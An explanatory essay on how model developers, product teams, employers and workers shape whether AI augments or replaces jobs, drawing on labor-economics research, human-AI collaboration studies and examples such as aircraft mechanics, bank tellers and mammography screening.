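# How product and training choices lead AI to augment or replace workers

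## What augmenting and replacing mean, and who chooses between them

Artificial intelligence can take over work that people used to do, which economists call automation, or it can make people better at their work or able to do new work, which they call augmentation. Many AI products do some of each. The mix depends on what the technology can do and on the choices of the company that trains the model, any other company that builds a product on it, the employer that buys the product and decides which staff get it, and the workers who decide how to use it.

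Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 such mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Most start in the military or at a federally approved school, and they must pass federal exams to be certified.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones, and laser and heat sensors. It guides an uncertified worker through an inspection or repair, and the worker needs only basic tools and a willingness to follow directions. Its makers hope to replace that worker too, once robots have good enough hands. Until then, an airline that uses it still employs people, and might employ more of them because each gets more done. But the airline has no reason to keep paying a mechanic's wage, because the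 hat supplies the knowledge that a mechanic was paid for.

The AMT Assistant works with a trained aircraft mechanic, who uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software recommends tests and procedures, completes the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. Mechanics who use it can take on rarer and harder faults. Novices can too, which has both benefits and drawbacks for a veteran who used to be the only person in the hangar able to trace an unusual fault.

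AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a virtual environment and later with live support on the job. Demand for this work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the new mechanics don't take work from people already in the trade.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A mechanic, for example, finds the fault, replaces the part and fills in the form. Some bundles are hard to break up. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) give the example of professionals who keep their own travel receipts and file their own claims because only the traveler knows what the money was for. Garicano, Li and Wu point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on both whether a machine can do a task and how costly it is to separate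 that task from the job.

Automation and augmentation both apply to tasks. In automation, a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do. In augmentation, the worker keeps the task, and a tool makes them better at it or able to do new tasks. One product can therefore do both to the same person. The AMT Assistant, for example, automates the mechanic's paperwork and augments the diagnosis.

Whether AI augments or replaces a worker in a task depends partly on how augmentation is defined. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on whether a person checks the AI's output. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose the AI finds the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report in one go, and the data scientist reads only the report.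 By the paper's definition, the AI has automated the data search and the analysis but augmented the drafting, because a person verifies the draft. If augmentation instead means help with a task that the worker keeps, the AI has automated the drafting too, and the data scientist has taken on a different task, checking. The definition matters when a company advertises a product that "augments" people, because the word can cover a worker who only reads the output.

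People have hoped for a real partnership with computers since interactive computing began. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work. Licklider expected this to last for a "fairly long interim" before machines outdid the human brain at most things. Licklider contrasted this with systems that designers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people stayed on to do whatever the machine could not. The Automator fits this description fairly well.

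### Why it matters which tasks go

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish skills from expertise. Skills are broad capabilities, such as analytical reasoning, leadership or dexterity, that are useful in many kinds of work. Expertise is the know-how for particular tasks, such as welding, translating or heart surgery. Expertise earns high pay only if valuable work requires it and few people have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers earn about $145,000. Crossing guards train for one to three days, while controllers need years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

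Two jobs can therefore lose a similar amount of work to machines and fare quite differently. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. Software took over mostly the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. It took over the more demanding part of the inventory clerks' work, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

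Employment and pay moved as this account predicts. Between 1980 and 2018, US employment of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Two occupations are weak evidence, and Autor and Thompson concede that bookkeeping jobs might have shrunk because more productive clerks had met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their better evidence is that the pattern holds across 303 occupations. Wages tended to rise and employment to fall where the remaining work became more expert, and the opposite tended to happen where it became less expert.

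They also find that the number of tasks matters separately. Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them. Adding tasks works like extra demand for the occupation, whereas raising the expertise it requires works like a cut in the supply of qualified workers. So to predict what a job will pay, one would have to know which parts of it AI will take over, not just that it will take over, say, 40 percent.

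### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and examine how each affects productivity, the value of expertise and labor's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and software. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

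| Kind of technology | Example | Productivity | Value of human expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises: workers do their existing tasks faster | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises: the machine does its existing task better | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
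| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Rises: a cheaper machine replaces labor | Falls for the task it takes over | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen | Rises: less specialized workers can do the task | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, lighting that senses occupancy | Rises: people meet demands they could not meet before | Rises | Rises |

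All five raise productivity, so productivity figures alone cannot show whether a tool is good for the people using it. The economists do not call the technology in the top row pro-worker, which will surprise most readers because it gives workers a better tool to use themselves.

Their reason is that a worker's earnings also depend on prices. In an invented example, an electrician installs 10 cables a day at $30 each and brings in $300. A faster tool doubles that to 20 cables. If competition pushes the price down to $20, the day brings in $400 and the electrician may well earn more. If the price falls to $12, the day brings in $240 with the same tool. Critics also start from this dependence on the market. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, rejects the label "pro-worker AI" altogether, arguing that AI's effect on labor is a property of the economy and not of the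 AI.

Expertise-leveling tools can help some workers and hurt others. Before the pulse oximeter, measuring a patient's blood oxygen took one person to draw the blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician clips on a device and reads a number. This has made the technician more valuable, but the other workers have become less scarce, unless they can move on to harder cases. The AMT Assistant has this problem, and so will any AI tool that helps beginners most.

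New task-creating technology avoids both difficulties. Fiber optics and sensor-driven lighting made the wiring of buildings larger and more complicated, and workers had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. That expertise was new, so it was scarce and no incumbent held it. The work also went to people, which pushes labor's share up. For these reasons, the authors call only this kind of technology "unambiguously pro-worker" and treat Liftoff as their clearest case.

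This standard is demanding, and it applies to workers as a group. New job titles are not enough to meet it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but they paid little and required skills that were common or quick to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues class these jobs as closer to more work than to new work. Still, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 did new work, in jobs introduced since 1970. Such jobs pay more than similar people earn in existing work, though the premium shrinks as others learn the skills. They also go disproportionately to younger and better-educated workers, so a clerk who loses a job at 58 may gain nothing from the new occupation that keeps labor's share of income up.

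### Who decides what

Most of the workplace tools discussed here run on a language model, which is software that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it write text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of turning such a model into a product and notes that different companies sometimes handle different stages.

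The model developer makes the first choices. It trains the model on a large and varied body of data, then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward signal, may reflect which of several answers people preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. By choosing what earns a high score, the developer determines much of what the model learns to do well. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, training doesn't reward the model for leaving a person better able to judge the next answer.

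A product team then turns the model into something people can use. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and other parts. At this stage, a model becomes a copilot or an agent. A copilot makes suggestions while the person does the work step by step. For example, as a programmer types, the tool proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rewrites them. An agent gets a goal in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, with much less human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The same model can power either. The product team decides what the person sees, what the software may access or change, and when it stops to ask the person, but the team is limited by the abilities the model gained in training.

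The employer decides which product to buy, who gets it, and what happens to the time it saves. Demirer and colleagues divide this choice into the short run and the long run. In the short run, a firm takes its jobs and wages as given and uses AI wherever that saves the most labor time. In the long run, it can also redesign the jobs, and wages depend on the skills the new jobs require. A firm that has installed AI without changing its jobs may therefore still have the long-run choice to make.

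Two tools compared by Acemoglu and colleagues show how much the employer's purpose can matter. Empowerment Companion, which a start-up built with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities, gives custodial workers prompts based on their work orders, such as which product will remove a grease stain. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists guess that the technology is not very different and attribute the contrast to intention, since Empowerment Companion supports workers' autonomy while Flex apparently enforces central control. The contrast may not last, because Empowerment Companion also uses computer vision to check that the cleaning is done, and the economists admit they cannot tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use it the way Amazon uses Flex. Johnson, in an explainer from MIT Sloan, says that replacing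 people "is just too easy" and that the outcome depends on what company leaders want from AI.

Workers have the last and narrowest choice. A mechanic using the AMT Assistant can try to diagnose the fault before looking at the recommendation, or can follow the recommendation without question and so turn an Assistant into an Automator. Many people also use AI for tasks outside their own occupation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites an OpenAI finding that, among ChatGPT work messages about the tasks of a particular occupation, 43.5 percent involve an occupation other than the user's own. This figure counts what people attempt and doesn't measure how well it turns out.

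AI can also augment one person while replacing another, as when a shop owner uses ChatGPT to write product descriptions that a freelancer used to write. Content writing makes up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled and about 1.3 percent of job posts on Upwork. From early 2023 to early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The data do not link individual ChatGPT users to individual clients, so Chin and colleagues cannot establish that ChatGPT use caused the decline, but they think some people now draft for themselves what they would once have paid for.

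## Can the design of a tool decide what happens to jobs?

A software company can decide whether its product writes a shop's product descriptions or helps a copywriter write them, but not how many descriptions shops want. Tadepalli's case against "pro-worker AI" rests on this limit. Tadepalli argues that economists can cleanly separate automation from augmentation only if they hold the rest of the economy fixed, but new technology always changes the rest of the economy. When something gets cheaper to make, people buy more of it. If they buy a lot more, an industry can automate much of its work and still need more workers than before, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

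A tool can also reduce jobs without doing any of the workers' tasks. Fertilizer only makes fields yield more, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Tadepalli grants that a tool can expand what workers can do, which is half of the definition of pro-worker technology, but says that the other half, whether their expertise becomes more valuable, depends on everyone else.

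### How much more would people have to buy?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect on jobs depends on buyers. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $60 for labor. A free tool halves the labor needed for each unit while wages stay the same, so the cost falls to $70. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost, so the price also falls by 30 percent.

The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If *e* is 1, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 1 percent. If *e* is the same at every price, a 30 percent price cut raises sales to 0.7^(−*e*) times their old level. Each unit takes half the labor, so employment becomes 0.5 × 0.7^(−*e*) times its old level.

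| Elasticity of demand | Units sold (100 before the tool) | Workers employed (100 before the tool) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 143 | 71 |
| 2 | 204 | 102 |

Employment is unchanged at an elasticity of about 1.94. As Tadepalli argues, the calculation is the same whether the tool took over half of the tasks or made people twice as fast at all of them.

The break-even elasticity also depends on labor's share of the cost. If labor were the whole cost, the price would halve and an elasticity of 1 would be enough to save the jobs. If labor were only 30 percent of the cost, the price would fall by 15 percent, and the elasticity would need to be above 4. If the seller faces no competition and keeps the price at $100, sales don't grow and half the jobs are lost.

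Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, expects job losses where demand is relatively fixed, as when one employee overseeing four checkout kiosks replaces four cashiers. Shoppers would have to buy about four times as much to keep all four employed. But this calculation covers only one industry, and customers who save $30 will spend it on something else that also takes workers to produce.

### Bank machines and the iPhone

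Tadepalli's best-known case, the cash machine (ATM), comes from *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). An ATM handled a transaction for 27 cents, against $1.07 for a human teller, and the average US branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. But because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, so the two changes roughly canceled out. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The total number of tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to a University of Michigan case study. This growth wasn't due to ATMs alone, because deregulation also let banks open more branches.

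Then customers began banking on their phones. Oks reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, notes that 36 percent of bank customers named branches as their main way of banking in 2007 and only 9 percent did in 2025. Schickling also points to a 2000 US law that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink ones, without which banking could hardly have gone fully digital. The table above has no row for this case, because customers wanted far fewer branch visits at any price.

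The ATM was built to do a teller's work but left tellers employed, whereas the iPhone eliminated many of their jobs. Tadepalli adds that the iPhone doesn't imitate workers and "certainly" meets the definition of a pro-worker technology. That seems hasty. Apple's engineers couldn't have known what the phone would do to bank branches, but the banks that wrote apps for depositing checks knew they were replacing a trip to the counter. The case is strong evidence that nobody can steer the job effects of a general-purpose device, or probably of a general-purpose AI model, but weaker evidence about a product that a team builds for a particular job.

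### Gans on the definition

The economist Joshua Gans, writing earlier in 2026, objects to the definition. A tool that expands what workers can do usually spreads an ability to more of them, which makes it less scarce and so lowers the value that should rise under the definition. Gans points out that education does the same thing, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. People who could read did very well when few others could, and mass schooling ended their advantage.

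Gans's point is a stronger objection to the label Acemoglu and colleagues use than to their analysis. They say outright that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society, and they single out technologies that create new kinds of work, because nobody yet has the expertise that work requires.

Gans's other complaint, that the effects are too hard to predict, is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a classroom tool that reads pupils' quiz answers and suggests to the teacher how to group the class and what to teach each group. They think the tool "might" lead schools to want more teachers. Gans replies that it might equally let more people teach effectively, which would make trained teachers less scarce. He would prefer economists to identify a cost that the market ignores, as they did with pollution, before they ask governments to favor one kind of AI over another.

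### Which expertise stays scarce

Even if Tadepalli is right about the number of jobs, two tools that cut the same number of hours can leave workers with very different jobs, as they did for accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson explain the difference with a model in which tasks run from the least to the most expert, and workers can do only the tasks at or below their own level. Each occupation bundles tasks from several levels, and everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify and pay falls for those already in the job. If it takes over an easier task, entry is as hard as before, and the experts spend more of their day on work that few others can do.

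To test this without relying on their own opinion of each job, they measured expertise by the vocabulary in official task descriptions, on the theory that expert work needs uncommon words specific to a field. They then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they estimate that wages rose 18 percent for each standard deviation increase in the expertise an occupation required, whether the occupation had gained or lost tasks overall. AI may work the same way. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that the launch of ChatGPT predicted slightly higher wages for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

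Designers can use this, since they choose which tasks a product takes over. Ride-hailing apps, for example, removed the need for drivers to know the streets. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. They think the apps, which also let drivers work without a taxi medallion, probably explain both changes.

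A Chinese delivery platform, by contrast, added a chatbot to its app to help couriers with hearing impairments. Couriers there have to phone customers to get into buildings, and the chatbot turns text into speech and speech into text for these calls. Hearing-impaired couriers had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience, but they got better reviews with the chatbot. The tool took over a task that is easy for most couriers but had been holding these couriers back.

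But designers only partly control how a tool affects jobs. A proofreading tool can spare a professor a chore while making an editorial assistant's skill less valuable, and its maker may sell it to both. The law also helps determine who can enter an occupation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the expertise a job requires can depend on occupational licensing as well as on technology. An airline that bought the Aviation Maintenance Automator, the imaginary hard hat that guides untrained workers through repairs, would still need certified mechanics as long as the rules required them to supervise uncertified ones.

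The model is also open to Tadepalli's objection. It assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1, so people buy a lot more when it gets cheaper. Where they don't, as with food, an occupation can keep its most expert tasks and still lose most of its workers.

### Who gains from a copilot and who from an agent

Designers also choose whether an AI system works alone or only gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how this choice affects pay. In the model, problems vary in difficulty, and each person can solve those within the limit of their knowledge. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but answering takes that person's time. So firms form in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions.

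Ide and Talamàs then add AI systems that all have the same level of knowledge and run on plentiful computing power. Autonomous AI can do routine work by itself as well as give advice, while non-autonomous AI, like a copilot, can only give advice.

The paper's formulas show why this matters so much to the least skilled workers. In one of its illustrative cases, the AI can solve 85 percent of problems, and answering a question takes half as much time as working on a problem. A person who can't solve any problems alone has to ask about all of them, so one AI adviser can serve two such people. With its help, each of them solves 85 percent of their problems.

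If AI can only advise, there is more computing power than anyone can use, so it costs nothing to rent and each person earns the full 0.85. If AI can also work alone, the computing power that advises two people could instead produce 0.85 by itself, so a firm must pay 0.85 to rent it. That rent comes to 0.425 per person, which leaves each person with 0.425. They get the same advice as before but earn half as much, because the computing power now has another profitable use.

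The most knowledgeable people, by contrast, benefit more from autonomous AI. It gives them cheap help with routine work, so each of them can apply their expertise to many more problems. A copilot can't do routine work for them, and it may compete with them as an adviser.

Autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people only if it is good enough. A basic version competes with them for routine work and draws away the best human advisers, who spend their time supervising AI instead. A person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's is always worse off. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because limiting AI to advice leaves computing power idle. A regulator who restricts autonomy therefore gives up output in exchange for more equality.

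Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why copilot experiments tend to find the largest gains among the least skilled workers, while job postings after ChatGPT's release fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives. They suggest employers were treating AI more as a basic co-worker than as a copilot.

Nobody in the model is unemployed, so it can't be used to answer Tadepalli on the number of jobs. The most knowledgeable people gain only while AI is less capable than they are, and they lose once it matches the best humans. The least knowledgeable can also gain from autonomous AI if it is advanced enough, but they gain more from free advice, and advice is free only if no AI in the economy can work alone. If one company sells a copilot while its competitors sell agents, computing power still has a profitable use elsewhere, so the copilot's users still have to pay for it. A single designer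 therefore can't bring about the more equal outcome, though a regulator perhaps could.

### Who holds control

Empowerment Companion, the assistant for custodial workers, and Amazon's Flex app for delivery drivers may well use similar technology, but they divide power differently between the worker and the employer. Design can determine much of that division. For example, when Empowerment Companion's camera check finds a cleaning job unfinished, it sends the cleaner back to fix the problem. A developer could show these results only to the cleaner or send them all to a manager. Teleperformance, a call-center company, uses software in Colombia that was deliberately designed to watch employees through cameras in their homes, mark them as idle if they stop typing for too long, and send managers screenshots if they eat at their desks.

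Control can also affect pay. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that when a firm can watch its workers this closely, it has less need to motivate them with a share of its profits. But they have no data on which of the two apps works better or for whom. An employer can also change the settings later.

### What a designer can and can't settle

The US patent office's search tool, More Like This, shows the limits of a designer's influence. Examiners used to rely on keyword searches to check whether an invention was new, sometimes sifting through thousands of documents in a day for a single application. With the new tool, which the office developed with Accenture Federal Services, an examiner marks a document as relevant and gets similar ones within seconds, even if they use different terms. The designers automated the tedious part of the job, but examiners can tell the tool which parts of a query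 matter most, and they still make the expert judgment about whether the invention is new.

The patent office decides how to use the hours the tool saves. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided that examiners spend the time on harder work, such as deeper comparisons with earlier inventions. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labor. Tadepalli describes this caveat as a question of whether the office hires fewer examiners, which isn't quite what they wrote, but either way the outcome depends on what the office does after it installs the software. Tadepalli concludes that a government can't certify such a tool as good for workers when it awards a grant or a prize. Tadepalli prefers taxes, competition law and a say for workers in how employers use AI, and would call these policies redistribution and drop the talk of better AI.

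That conclusion holds for total employment and for wages. Both depend on how much more people buy, how many others can do the work, what the law requires and how employers share the gains, which designers can't decide. But designers influence which tasks a person keeps, how much skill those tasks take, and whether the worker or the employer controls how the work gets done. Speakers on an MIT Sloan panel with Acemoglu warned that these choices become harder to reverse once many firms have adopted a system.

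## Deciding which tasks people keep

For each task, a product team can ask whether workers want to hand it over, whether the AI can do it reliably, and whether a person would still improve the result. The answers can conflict. A mechanic may be glad to hand over the paperwork but want to keep diagnosing faults, even if software becomes good at both.

### What workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether losing it would put their job at risk. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task if the system could do all of it. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well the systems of early 2025 could do the same tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks that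 people do on computers.

Workers leaned toward automation for 46 percent of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. Only 7 percent of tasks drew strong support, with an average rating of 4 or higher. In arts, design and media, workers leaned toward automating just 17 percent of tasks. One of these workers wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

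Shao and colleagues combine the two sets of ratings into a map with four zones.

| | AI can do the task | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | "Green light": a good place to deploy AI | "R&D opportunity": worth researching |
| Workers want to keep it | "Red light": deploy with caution | "Low priority" |

Ratings of what AI can do correlate only weakly, at 0.17, with ratings of what workers want it to do. Start-ups don't seem to follow workers' wishes either. The researchers had a language model match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks in WORKBank, and 41 percent of the matches fell in the two zones where workers want to keep the task. The number of companies per task was about the same in all four zones, so although the researchers call this a mismatch, investors seem indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them.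 That isn't surprising when employers buy the software. The companies clustered around software development and business analysis, while many tasks that workers would gladly give up received little investment.

The study also used a Human Agency Scale to rate how much a person should stay involved in each task. The scale describes how much the AI depends on the person, whereas most autonomy scales describe how much the machine does. At H1, the AI does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3, the person and the AI work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the AI can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

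In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3, an equal partnership between the worker and the AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts rated most of the work of computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents H1, meaning that AI could do it alone. They rated only the work of mathematicians and aerospace engineers mainly H5, meaning that it depends on continuous human involvement, and the rating for mathematicians already looks dated.

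These ratings are all opinions. The experts based theirs on what they knew of existing systems and agreed with each other only moderately. A worker who picks H3 wants a partnership with the AI, but that doesn't show the partnership would outperform the AI alone. A company would have to test that on its own work.

Sorting tasks one at a time may also be too narrow. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (2026), Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that agents can now carry out much of a workflow, so managers should choose a few valuable workflows and redesign them. One of their criteria for choosing is the risk that AI will substitute for workers. Whoever redesigns a workflow still has to decide which steps people do or check.

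### When a person and an AI do better together

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. An AI can help a person without meeting this standard. If the person alone would get 60 percent of cases right, the AI alone 80 percent and the two together 70 percent, the AI improves the person's results, but the pair does worse than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone.

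The pairs fell 0.27 short of the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results covered open-ended work, so the true gain could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so each partner can do a different part. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

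Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two experiments with the same interface and an equally accurate AI show this difference.

| Correct answers | Bird photographs | Fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 81% | 55% |
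| Person and AI together | 90% | 69% |
| At least one of them right, if their errors are unrelated | 95% | 88% |

The calculation in the last row suggests that both pairs could have beaten their better partner if they had a way to tell who was right. On the same assumption, when only one partner was right about a bird, the pair chose the right answer about 86 percent of the time. For the reviews, the figure was only about 60 percent, below the 69 percent that the pair would have reached by always siding with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI on it.

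Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat their earlier review for generative AI, which produces text and images. They pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Pairs again beat people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Among the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.35 standard deviations. On average, then, generative AI has not brought the complementarity that a team choosing a product now could reasonably hope for.

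The newer data also weaken the case for a rule that people should create while AI decides, or the reverse. People gained most from AI in decision tasks because its advantage over them was larger there. In creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally well on their own. These gains come from comparing human-AI pairs with people working alone, so they don't directly contradict the 2024 result for creative work.

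In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is a more useful finding for designers. The earlier review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps. But the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so *AutoAnalysis* can't establish that the division caused the improvement. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

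A team may still have good reasons to keep a person who lowers the average score, for example because the law requires one. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) propose two tests for such cases in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. The person lists the answers they think plausible, and the AI returns a revised list. The AI should rarely drop the correct answer if the person listed it, and should usually add it if the person missed it.

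In an invented example, a doctor lists the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases. An AI then revises the lists, removing the right diagnosis from 4 of those 80 and adding it to 12 of the other 20, so 88 lists now include it. The AI has helped the doctor, but if the AI alone would have listed the right diagnosis in 92 cases, the pair still isn't complementary, and neither test would show that.

### Does judgment stay with people?

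One popular division of work gives execution to AI and leaves judgment to people, much as Licklider proposed in 1960. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some critics agree that taste is a human trait that nobody can teach a machine. An earlier LessWrong post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, tried to measure taste in research and concluded that LLMs do not surpass humans at it.

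Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly tested one kind of judgment, the ability to design AI research experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The expert or model being tested describes an experiment in words. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The expert or model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until 40 hours of computing time on a single AI chip run out.

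The test has eight tasks, including choosing training data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

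If a research lab had assigned coding to AI and experimental design to people, its people would therefore be doing a task that AI now does better, at least on problems like these. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, it rises sixteenfold in a year, and a division of labor written into job descriptions or a product's interface could be out of date before the company finishes introducing it. It makes more sense to treat the division as provisional and retest it whenever the model changes.

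TasteVal tests only part of a researcher's judgment, however. The experts and models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. Progress was also unusually easy to measure, because every task came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half, though the drop could be chance with so few tasks.

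The models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. But the experts showed no advantage in originality, since neither their submissions nor any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

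TasteVal also didn't test experts working with Opus 5.5, since the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert who only checked for random variation might still improve the model's work. TasteVal is strong evidence that experimental design is no longer reliably a task for people, but it doesn't show whether a person still adds something.

Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its answers only 77 percent of the time. If experts differ that much, a company will struggle to show whether its people or a model choose better problems.

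### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence from ordinary work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI determined how many radiologists read the images.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the marks. They could see the risk score throughout.

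The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and expected it to make them more alert with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. But a radiologist still read every examination and made the final decision on whether to call the woman back for more tests. For the riskiest 1 percent, the instructions were to call her back unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

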